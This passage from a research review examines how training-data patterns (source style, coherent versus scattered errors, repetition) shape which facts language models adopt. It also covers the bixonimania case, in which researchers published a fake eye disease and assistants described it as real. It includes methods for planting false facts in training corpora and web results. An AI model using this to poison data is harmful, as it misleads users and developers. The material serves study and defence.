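| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written like a novel, so it did not come from matching the test's style. Pythia (77.3%) and the Chinese models Baichuan (60.1%) and DeepSeek (57.2%) also preferred newspapers to social media.

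Li and colleagues propose that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they added neutral texts about some of the people whose details differed between novels and newspapers. When nine neutral texts supported the novels' version for every one that supported the newspapers' version, the model came to prefer novels even for people whose details had no such support. The preference disappeared when the neutral texts supported both versions equally.

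This makes their explanation plausible, but the original preference could have a simpler cause. A newspaper-style text might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing", while a novel-style one describes a city that "gave birth to a person destined to make a mark". Models also learned the newspaper texts faster when there was no conflict. The models may therefore have preferred the formal versions partly because those versions stated the facts more plainly.

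### Learning which sources are reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, removed differences in style by using random strings as sources. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced names with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions of aliases, each beginning with one of two random tags, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and those with the second never did.
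2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases with both tags, but with no questions or answers.

The researchers then asked the model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, about the new aliases. It answered slightly but consistently better across 20 runs when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from later text.

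The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with larger batches and disappeared in some word orders, such as when the alias came after the name. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which does not fit the simple account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. They tested only artificial data.

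More recent training experiments have had mixed results. Apparent authority hardly mattered in the SDF experiments, but they didn't include competing sources. Everyday language lowered adoption mainly on a test whose descriptions were highly technical. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that giving models each document's web address during pretraining made learning more efficient. It suggests that models may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may only group similar documents without distinguishing their quality.

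The order in which a model sees statements could be another cue. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model on six similar datasets in sequence. Simple classifiers applied to its activations could then distinguish names it had learned about early from those it had learned about late with about 90% accuracy. A model could in principle use this information to favor newer statements, but the experiment does not show that it does.

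### Sources that models prefer in a prompt

Most recent tests of source reliability put conflicting statements in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models from four families two tables with conflicting details about an invented person, place or thing, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

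Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all the models preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no new source. When they instead attributed a single table to two social media users, the models still preferred the government's.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) also found that models share preferences among real sources. Khan and colleagues attached different news outlets, journals or online shops to equivalent content and asked 12 models from six providers to choose. Where models had strong preferences, their rankings were strongly correlated. Khan and colleagues suggest this may come from shared web data. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

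Models may prefer reliable sources without consistently following them. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently prioritized the reliable source when two sources conflicted, though reasoning models did better. Prompt tests also can't show what happens in pretraining, where training gradually adjusts the model's parameters and the model doesn't have both statements in its input at once.

### How a shared preference could produce agreement

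If the same preferences operate during training, two models could agree even when their corpora contain opposite majorities. Suppose that newspapers and social media give different dates for an event. Developer A's corpus has 40 newspaper texts with one date and 60 posts with the other. Developer B's has 60 newspaper texts and 40 posts. If every text counts equally, the two models will prefer different dates. Now suppose that a newspaper text has twice the effect of a post:

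Developer A: newspapers 2 × 40 = 80, posts 60

Developer B: newspapers 2 × 60 = 120, posts 40

Both models now prefer the newspapers' date. They would agree without sharing any training documents, and even if the newspapers were wrong. The cause would be a broader pattern in both corpora that taught the models to learn more from newspaper-style text.

The preferences that Li and colleagues measured are probably too weak to explain much agreement on their own. Llama 2 chose the newspaper version over the social media version 60.7% of the time, and Pythia 77.3%. If the two models' choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 56% of the details (0.607 × 0.773 + 0.393 × 0.227), slightly more than the 50% expected without any preference.

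A large difference in counts would also outweigh a modest preference for one type of source. If Developer A's corpus had 10 newspaper texts and 90 posts, each newspaper text would need more than nine times the effect of a post for the model to give the newspapers' answer. Source preferences are therefore most likely to matter when the counts are fairly close.

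## Consistent errors compared with scattered errors

False statements about a fact can share the same error or each contain a different one. If a thousand web pages miscopy a date differently, no single wrong date becomes common. If they all copy it from one faulty encyclopedia entry, the same wrong date appears a thousand times. Earlier experiments hinted that this difference matters. Consistent documents helped Slocum and colleagues plant false claims, while O'Brien and colleagues had little success with errors that varied from text to text.

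In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and coherent errors by training small models from scratch on math problems with correct and false solutions. *Random errors* differ from case to case and follow no rule. *Coherent errors* all follow one rule, so the false solutions are consistent with each other. Krestnikov later added stronger controls, withdrew several claims and retitled the paper *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

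### Two solutions to every problem

The main training corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. Each appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so neither kind of solution is more frequent. The models also start with no knowledge of math, whereas Churina and colleagues' models had already learned the true answers.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and gives 2x + 15. A random error in the subtraction might give 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, every solution to this type of problem uses the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, so the bracket becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

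### Why one false answer is a misleading comparison

When errors are random, comparing the model's probability for the correct answer with its probability for one false answer makes the model look more truthful than it is.

Suppose a model has no bias toward truth and only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the other 50% among the possible errors. If there are five equally likely errors, each gets 10%. The correct answer is then more likely than any single error, and it holds 83% of the probability in each pair (0.5 / 0.6). With N equally likely errors, this share is N / (N + 1), so it rises with the number of errors even though the model still has no bias toward truth.

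Krestnikov's solution was to count all the false answers together:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 50%, which correctly indicates no preference. The calculation requires a complete list of the false answers, which Krestnikov could produce because a program had generated the errors. With coherent errors, each problem has only one false answer, so the simple comparison and the aggregate share use the same two probabilities.

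### A modest preference against random errors

In models with 86 million parameters, the aggregate share was 59.0% after training on random errors and 48.8% after training on coherent ones. The models therefore modestly preferred correct answers to random errors but did not prefer them to coherent errors. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to solution length, because the coherent false solutions were about half a character shorter on average.

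When paired with a single random error, the correct answer held 77.6% of the probability and won 87.4% of the pairs. These figures exaggerate the distance from 50% by a factor of three to four.

Krestnikov used a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a false solution but not both. The table gives the aggregate share for each model size.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions | Random errors, one solution | Coherent errors, one solution |
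|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't do the math spreads its probability over many wrong answers whatever it has learned about truth, so the low figures in the second column don't mean that small models prefer falsehoods. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false solutions, where the share should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%. A share above 50% is therefore clear evidence of a preference for truth, but a share below 50% is ambiguous.

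The models also wrote more correct solutions after training on random errors. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% after training on coherent errors. However, a model that favors neither correct answers nor errors could produce this gap as well. If it spreads half of its probability over many errors, the correct answer can still be the most likely answer.

### Larger models and predictable errors

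Random errors differ from coherent ones in two ways. There are more possible false answers, and the model can't predict which one will appear. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov kept the list of false answers used for scoring and changed how they were chosen for the corpus.

In one version, the false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, selected by the last digit of one of the numbers. If the digit 7 always selected an offset of 3, for example, the false answer to 12 × 7 would be 87. A model can learn such a rule. The table compares this version with random and coherent errors in larger models, which use the more recent Qwen3 design and answer problems absent from their training data.

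| How the corpus chose the false answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One rule for all problems | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The main result therefore holds up to 3.08 billion parameters, and the preference against random errors does not appear to grow with size in this range. The three largest sizes have only two training runs per condition. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2% on random errors, which is too close to 50% to settle whether the effect depends on the design.

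Making the errors predictable removed the advantage of the correct answer. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which was harder for the models to learn, the share at 474 million parameters was about 49%. Krestnikov also tried a rule that used all the numbers in the problem. No model learned it, and the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. This suggests that predictable errors remove the advantage only when the model can learn the pattern.

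The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected. Combined with the model's share below 50%, this implies that it gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, 23% to the selected false answer and the remaining third to other false answers. The low share may reflect greater uncertainty about the math rather than a shift toward the false system. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally capable.

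### When the false system is more common

Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and coherent false solutions in the smallest model's training data. Each problem in this experiment has only one false answer, so simple comparisons are fair.

| Correct / false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
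| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

The small model preferred the false system overall as soon as that system was more common in the training data. At 40/60, a model that reproduced the frequencies exactly would have preferred the false system in every pair. The small model was less consistent, but nothing in the results suggests that the system's falsehood made the model less likely to prefer it.

Correct answers did better against random errors. When models with 86 million parameters had four random errors for each correct solution, the aggregate share was 36.1%, well above the 20% that an indifferent model would give. With two random errors for each correct solution, the share was 44.9%, compared with 33.3% for an indifferent model.

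### Turning France into Japan throughout Wikipedia

The math results might apply only to math, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison with Wikipedia paragraphs. A program replaced the names of people, places and organizations, and also dates and numbers. In the coherent version, it replaced each item the same way everywhere. For example, every "France" became "Japan". Krestnikov then trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on equal amounts of original and altered text. On new paragraphs, the models preferred the original to the altered version in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

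A complete exchange of names is close to the best possible case for a falsehood because it preserves the relations between the names. The altered paragraphs support one another as well as the originals do, whereas a false claim on the web usually leaves some contradicting facts in place.

With random replacements, the models preferred the original in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this because a typical paragraph had eight replaced names, each with many possible substitutes, so an indifferent model would have preferred the original almost every time. The aggregate share was also uninformative. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible substitutes, and a model trained only on unaltered text gave the right name just 5.6% of the total.

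### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The original paper argued that models prefer truth more strongly as the false system takes more information to describe. Its evidence came from corpora in which the false solutions followed one of several rules, chosen at random for each problem. As the number of rules grew, the correct answer won more comparisons, but the aggregate share did not rise.

| Number of false rules | Pairs won by the correct answer | Aggregate share |
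|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

More rules meant more possible false answers, so each false answer was less likely and the correct one could more easily outscore it. The models in this test, which were the smallest ones, did not assign any more probability to the correct answers. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim and two others. One was that models score below chance on coherent errors, but the low scores turned out to reflect the length of the solutions. The other was that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

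A second test of the same idea, using false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, produced an exception to the main result. With one stored number, every false solution followed a single consistent rule, so the aggregate share should have been near 50%. It was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and between 57.5% and 63.0% in smaller models. Krestnikov can't explain this. A single consistent rule removed the preference for truth in all the other corpora, but something about this rule evidently made it less competitive. Answer length was not the cause.

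### Why compression is only an interpretation

Krestnikov's proposed explanation starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. An ideal compressor would describe a corpus of correct and false solutions in four parts:

total length = L(correct rules) + L(false rules) + L(source of each solution) + L(solutions given their source)

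Here L is a length in bits, and the "source" of a solution is the set of rules that produced it. Coherent errors need only one extra set of rules, about as short as the correct set. Random errors have no short description, so the compressor must store each one separately. This account is consistent with models favoring correct answers over random errors but not over coherent ones.

The account also predicts that adding false rules should favor the correct answers, but their aggregate share fell as the number of rules grew. The prediction follows from the extra bits needed to record which false rule each problem uses. If one of N rules is chosen at random for each problem, this takes log₂ N bits per problem, or about 3,300 bits per thousand problems with ten rules.

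Krestnikov tried to measure compression more directly with gzip, a file-compression program. Across nine kinds of corpus, correct answers won more pairs when the false solutions were harder to compress than the correct ones (correlation 0.67). But four of the nine corpora had several rules, and adding rules both makes the text more varied and inflates the number of pairs won. When Krestnikov used the aggregate share for the corpora with one to ten rules, the correlation was −0.90, although five points are too few to establish a reversal.

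The digit test can't settle the question, because a rule that a model can learn is easier to predict and also takes less space to store. Krestnikov concludes that these models fail to filter out consistent or learnable falsehoods, and presents compression as only one possible interpretation.

### Learning who tends to tell the truth

Krestnikov's corpora contained no clues about the source of each solution. Real text often does, and Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use such clues to separate truth from falsehood. They suggested that a model learns which writers are similar in style and in what they assert, and groups the mostly truthful ones into a *persona*. The model then infers from the prompt which persona applies and continues the text as that persona would.

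Their controlled experiment used invented arithmetic operators with two possible meanings each. For example, an operator might mean addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. For each operator, the researchers randomly chose one meaning to be true. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each agent had its own probability of using the true meaning.

Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from seven agents. Three agents used all four operators, while the other four used only three of the operators. They then tested how the model completed equations for these four agents with the operator they had never used. When two of the first three agents were truthful throughout and the third was untruthful throughout, the model gave true answers for a truthful agent among the four and false answers for an untruthful one. When each of the first three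 was truthful about only two operators, the model's answers showed no clear pattern. It gave false answers for the most truthful of the four, because the most similar agent in its training data had been wrong about that operator.

Both meanings of an operator are consistent rules, so this experiment shows how a model could keep two coherent systems apart, but not that it prefers the true one. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and the model learned the untruthful group as readily as the truthful one. It seemed to compute both answers, because simple classifiers could recover the true answer from its activations in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, whichever kind of agent the equation named. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they made true and false answers equally easy to compute, which may not be true of real text.

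They also looked for personas in Alpaca, an early chat model. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not have learned the new answers from the old ones. But it could have learned a habit, such as answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%.

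### False statements that occur together

A model might also detect falsehood without recognizing the writer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If they do, detecting one falsehood helps a model predict the next.

The evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators judged whether each event happened. They labeled about 2.1% of the events false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This support is weaker than it appears because the "false" label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as containing a false event.

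The controlled experiment is more informative. Each training example had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In 99% of examples both attributes were correct. In the rest, the researchers drew both at random from 512 possibilities. A model that can tell from the first pair whether an example is true will predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, the average saving approaches:

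saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

ρ is the proportion of true examples. When ρ is 99%, the saving is 0.08 bits per example, compared with a maximum of 1 bit when ρ is 50%.

Even this small incentive was enough to make a one-layer model's activations separate true examples from false ones. The model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation began after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct second attribute when the first was wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same sequence in small models trained on simple English sentences about facts.

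Llama 3 8B, a large pretrained model, gave the correct ending of a factual statement roughly 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is consistent with models having learned that falsehoods cluster, but a general tendency to imitate the preceding text would have a similar effect.

The false attributes in the toy experiment were random errors, and "true" meant the attribute that usually accompanied a subject. If the same wrong attribute appeared with a subject more often than the right one in a corpus, this mechanism would presumably treat the wrong one as true.

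All of these mechanisms use patterns within the text, and the same kind of falsehood could escape each of them. A wrong date that reputable newspapers copied from one another would be predictable, would come from sources the model associates with truth, and would appear among true statements.

### How consistent errors affect agreement

To see what these results imply for agreement, suppose two models train on text in which half of the statements about a fact are true, and both reproduce those frequencies. The table compares errors scattered evenly over five false answers with errors that all give the same false answer.

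| | Scattered errors | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each false answer | 10% | 50% |
| The two models agree | 30% | 50% |
| Agreed answers that are true | 83% | 50% |

The 30% comes from 0.5² + 5 × 0.1². A consistent error makes the models agree more often but their agreement less reliable. Someone who treated high agreement as a sign of truth would draw the wrong conclusion from this comparison.

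In this example, scattered errors cancel without any preference for truth. If each model gave the true answer 59% of the time, the share that Krestnikov measured, and spread its other answers evenly over the same five errors, 91% of agreed answers would be true. Most of the improvement over 50% would still come from the scattering. Agreed answers could therefore be accurate more because human mistakes vary than because anything in training favors truth.

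Asking more models helps when errors are scattered and hurts when they are consistent. Suppose that 60% of the statements about a fact are false and that each of 15 models draws its answer independently with these frequencies. If the false statements are split evenly among five wrong answers, the true answer gets about six votes and each wrong answer about two, so the true answer usually wins. If the false statements all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins a majority 79% of the time. With 101 models, it wins about 98% of the time.

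*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for this limit. If N models are each right with probability p, and ρ now stands for the average correlation between their results, the proportion of models that are right varies between questions as follows:

variance = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the majority becomes dependable as long as p is above one half. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 models provide only as much information as about three independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above 3.3. Correlations of this size seem realistic. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's 2026 finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only as much information as about two independent votes.

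Consistent errors are also harder to notice, because they produce no contradictions. Even in the text verdicts that Gorbett and colleagues studied, contradictions exposed only 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

The correlations in these studies may not come from errors in shared data, because tempting wrong options can also produce them. Krestnikov trained several models on each corpus but reports averages rather than how often the models agreed. The calculations above therefore remain predictions.

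If some errors differ between models, choosing more varied models should reduce wrong majority answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups, and found that the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. But correct majority answers also fell on that test, by 1.2 per 100, and the diverse groups left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. On the hardest questions, diversity therefore mostly replaced wrong majority answers with no majority.

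## A fake disease published on the open web

Almira Osmanovic Thunström does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg. In early 2024, she and her team invented an eye condition called *bixonimania*. They described it in a few documents on the open web and checked whether commercial AI assistants would repeat it. Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, they did not control the models' training data.

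Within weeks, assistants from several companies were describing bixonimania as real. These first answers came so soon that they probably reflect live web search more than training, so the case may not be the large-scale version of the laboratory experiments that it resembles.

### What the team published

The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March 2024. On April 26 and May 6, it uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. This account comes from Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in Nature.

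The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about 1 in 90,000 people. It reports that a machine learning model detected the disorder with 92% accuracy, and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up." The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomized trial in which four weeks of blue light raised eyelid pigmentation by 15%. The participants were "fifty made-up individuals", and the subtitle says the trial had "an r-BS design".

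The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the author's university does not exist. The funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The first paper also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for contributing her lab on the USS Enterprise. Other clues require background knowledge. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, roughly the range from green to red. The second paper mentions skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI.

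The abstracts omit the plainest clues that the disease is fake. The first paper's abstract gives the prevalence, the supposed cause and the 92% accuracy, and only the wavelengths are obviously wrong. An assistant that found the paper through search and read only the abstract would have missed the admission in the results section.

The clues might not have helped in training either. When Slocum and colleagues put explicit warnings at the top of synthetic documents, models still adopted most claims that were not egregiously false.

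### What the assistants answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine. Google's Gemini said it "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, Heilig's guest post on the website of the Medical University of Vienna's library, reports that Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, described the disease's prevalence on April 27.

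Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discolored eyelids and blue light. Smithsonian magazine does not match each answer to its question, although the word "indeed" in Copilot's answer suggests that the question had named the disease. A question such as "What is bixonimania?" implies that the condition exists and supplies a search term that leads straight to the team's documents.

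Osmanovic Thunström described a harder test in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she mentioned only pink eyelids, the assistants suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and the conversation had turned to long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT were not independent and could have shared an error for that reason alone. The quoted answers also come without the totals needed to calculate an adoption rate or an agreement rate, namely how many questions the team asked and how often an assistant answered that it knew of no such disease.

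### Why the first answers point to web search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting the documents to enter Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But she thought that the blog posts were too few to have an effect and that a filter would stop the preprints, so she was surprised when the assistants picked up both.

The early answers probably did not come from training, because developers take months to turn new web text into a released model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) compares models' release dates with their training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 almost five months after its cutoff, and Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash about 16 months after. If the lag in 2024 was similar, the training data for a model in use that April ended before the first blog post was published.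 An assistant with search, however, can use a page as soon as the search engine has indexed it.

Perplexity's answer is the clearest case because it came one day after the first preprint appeared with its figure of 1 in 90,000. One of the Medium posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have given a figure earlier, but it was only six weeks old, which is still too recent for pretraining.

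In CJR's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reasoned the same way about a news event. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about the US attack on Caracas two days after it happened. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the answer must have come from search.

Some of the bixonimania answers may have come from neither route. Language models often produce plausible descriptions of terms missing from their training data, and a model could call an unfamiliar disease "relatively rare" without any source. Blue light is much harder to guess from the name, so Gemini's answer is better evidence that the team's text had reached the assistant, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

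### Turning search off

Virtualization Review's *Knowledge Cutoff Dates and Internet Search Abilities of Top Online AI Models* (2024) found that many assistants could search the web by May 2024, but some free ones could not. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports whether search was on for each bixonimania answer.

The simplest check is to ask the same question with search on and off. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, did this with terms that one website had coined for its company ratings, such as "Kin Score". The terms appeared 43 times in answers with search on, but never in the 99 scored claims that three models made about 22 companies with search off. The contrast is clear, but the terms could not have appeared with search off if the models' training had ended before the website introduced them.

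Even when a model can search the web, its answer may not come from search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study of eleven models on questions meant to test search agents. The models could still answer many of the questions after the researchers removed their search tools.

### Comparing training cutoffs

If a model still describes bixonimania as real with search off, it may have learned about the fake disease in training, or it may be guessing. Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps separate these explanations. A model with a cutoff before March 2024 can't have trained on the team's documents, so it can serve as a control.

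Several models from 2026 have training cutoffs after the team published its documents but before Nature exposed them, including Gemini 3.5 Flash (January 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025). The table shows what it would mean if a model described the disease as real.

| Training cutoff | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | A guess | Search or a guess |
| Mid-2024 to March 2026 | Training or a guess | Search, training or a guess |
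| After April 2026 | Training or a guess, although the data may include reports of the hoax | Any of the three, although search may find reports of the hoax |

Newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. In particular, they may be better at recognizing that a term is unfamiliar. To allow for this, experimenters could ask the same models about a second invented disease that no one has ever published:

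training effect = (later model's rate − earlier model's rate for bixonimania) − (later model's rate − earlier model's rate for the unpublished disease)

The rate is how often a model describes the disease as real with search off. Suppose that between the earlier model and the later one, it falls from 40% to 30% for bixonimania and from 40% to 10% for the unpublished disease. The formula gives −10 − (−30) = 20 percentage points, because without the planted documents the rate for bixonimania should have fallen by 30 points instead of 10. Looking at bixonimania alone would miss this effect. The calculation assumes that the two names are equally convincing, so using many unpublished names would be better than using one.

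### Leaving the name out of the question

When a question describes only the symptoms, a correct answer is much less likely to be a guess. A model might guess that bixonimania is an eye condition, but it is very unlikely to produce that word by chance when asked about pink eyelids. If search is off and the disease hasn't been mentioned earlier in the conversation or in the assistant's stored memory of the user, even one answer containing the word would be strong evidence that the model learned it in training.

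With search on, an assistant could also give the same answer by searching for pink eyelids and blue light and finding the papers. Osmanovic Thunström's symptom questions therefore show that the assistants could bring up the disease without being given its name, but not where they got it.

No one seems to have published a test of bixonimania that combines these checks.

### A citation in a medical journal

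By the end of 2024, at least one article from outside the team also presented the disease as real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Their article in the journal Cureus called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and gave a reference.

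The article reported no cases of bixonimania, but it did find that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens, so the invented disease appeared alongside a real measurement that seemed to support it. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the assistants more likely to treat the disease as real. This could plausibly have happened through either search or training, but no one has compared the same model's answers from before and after the article was published.

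The article also makes it harder to count sources. An assistant that found both the preprint and the article would appear to have two sources for the disease, although the article took it from the preprint.

### Answers after the hoax became known

Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that ChatGPT gave Nature two conflicting answers in March 2026. ChatGPT first called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it said the disease was real. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature that the company's technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

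This reversal is weak evidence about what the model had learned. Assistants give different answers to the same question, and a company may switch between versions of a model. The assistant may also have searched one time and not the other, since the Tow Center found that assistants were inconsistent about when they searched.

Cureus retracted the article by Banchhor and colleagues after Nature asked about it, and Nature published its report on April 7, 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* three days later because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several assistants then began giving corrected answers.

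Corrections this fast again suggest that the models were using search. A model with search off would normally keep whatever it had learned until the developer updated it. But the false documents disappeared at almost the same time as news stories about the hoax appeared, so it is unclear from the corrections which change mattered more. Developers could also have added a specific correction once the story became embarrassing.

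### Compared with the laboratory experiments

Tian and Rizoiu chose the training text and how much of it to use in the false-capitals experiments, but in the bixonimania case, each company's systems determined whether the false documents reached its assistant. The false answers also appeared in finished products, after any filtering and post-training the companies had applied.

The case also shows that two assistants can give the same false answer because they found the same web page, even if their developers trained them on entirely different text. This can happen within a day of the page appearing, and experiments that alter only training data can't detect it.

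The case is much weaker evidence about training than the laboratory work. It has no control, and the companies don't disclose whether or how often the documents appeared in their training data. Also, as with Hubble's invented people, there were no true facts about bixonimania for the documents to displace.

A controlled version would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could invent 40 harmless terms, choose 20 at random to publish, and vary the number of pages about each. They could ask assistants about all 40, with search on and off. The unpublished terms would be the baseline, like Hubble's zero-copy texts.

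The number of published pages could still differ from the number the model was trained on, because crawlers may miss a page, and cleaning or deduplication may remove it. Fractl (2026), a marketing agency that studied how models learn about companies, avoided this problem by using OLMo 2, whose public training text has a searchable index of about 4 trillion tokens. With such an index, experimenters could count how often each invented term appeared in the training data.

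## How many exposures a false fact needs

Osmanovic Thunström's team put only a few documents about bixonimania on the web. In laboratory experiments, researchers have planted anything from one passage to thousands of statements about each fact. These amounts are hard to compare because the researchers count copies, documents, tokens or percentages, plant the text at different stages of training, and define success differently.

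### Converting a count into a share

A token share follows from the number of copies and their length:

token share = copies × tokens per copy / total training tokens

For example, 256 copies of a 100-token text total 25,600 tokens, which is about 0.000026% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and about 0.000005% of a corpus of 500 billion.

The size of the whole corpus matters as much as the amount of planted text. In the false-capitals experiments, Tian and Rizoiu gave their two smallest models about 33,000 exposures to false statements, each 8 to 20 tokens long, which made up 35% of a small corpus. The same exposures would make up only a few millionths of a percent of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, the size of Llama 3's.

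Repeated passes over a corpus also increase the number of exposures without changing the token share. Three passes triple both the exposures to each planted text and the total number of training tokens.

Even with a common unit, there may be no single number of exposures at which a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that learning has no clear cutoff and treats recall as a function of how often the model has encountered the fact. Its count of encounters is approximate, because it includes any sentence that contains both the subject and the answer, even if the sentence doesn't state the relation between them.

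### Learning and forgetting between exposures

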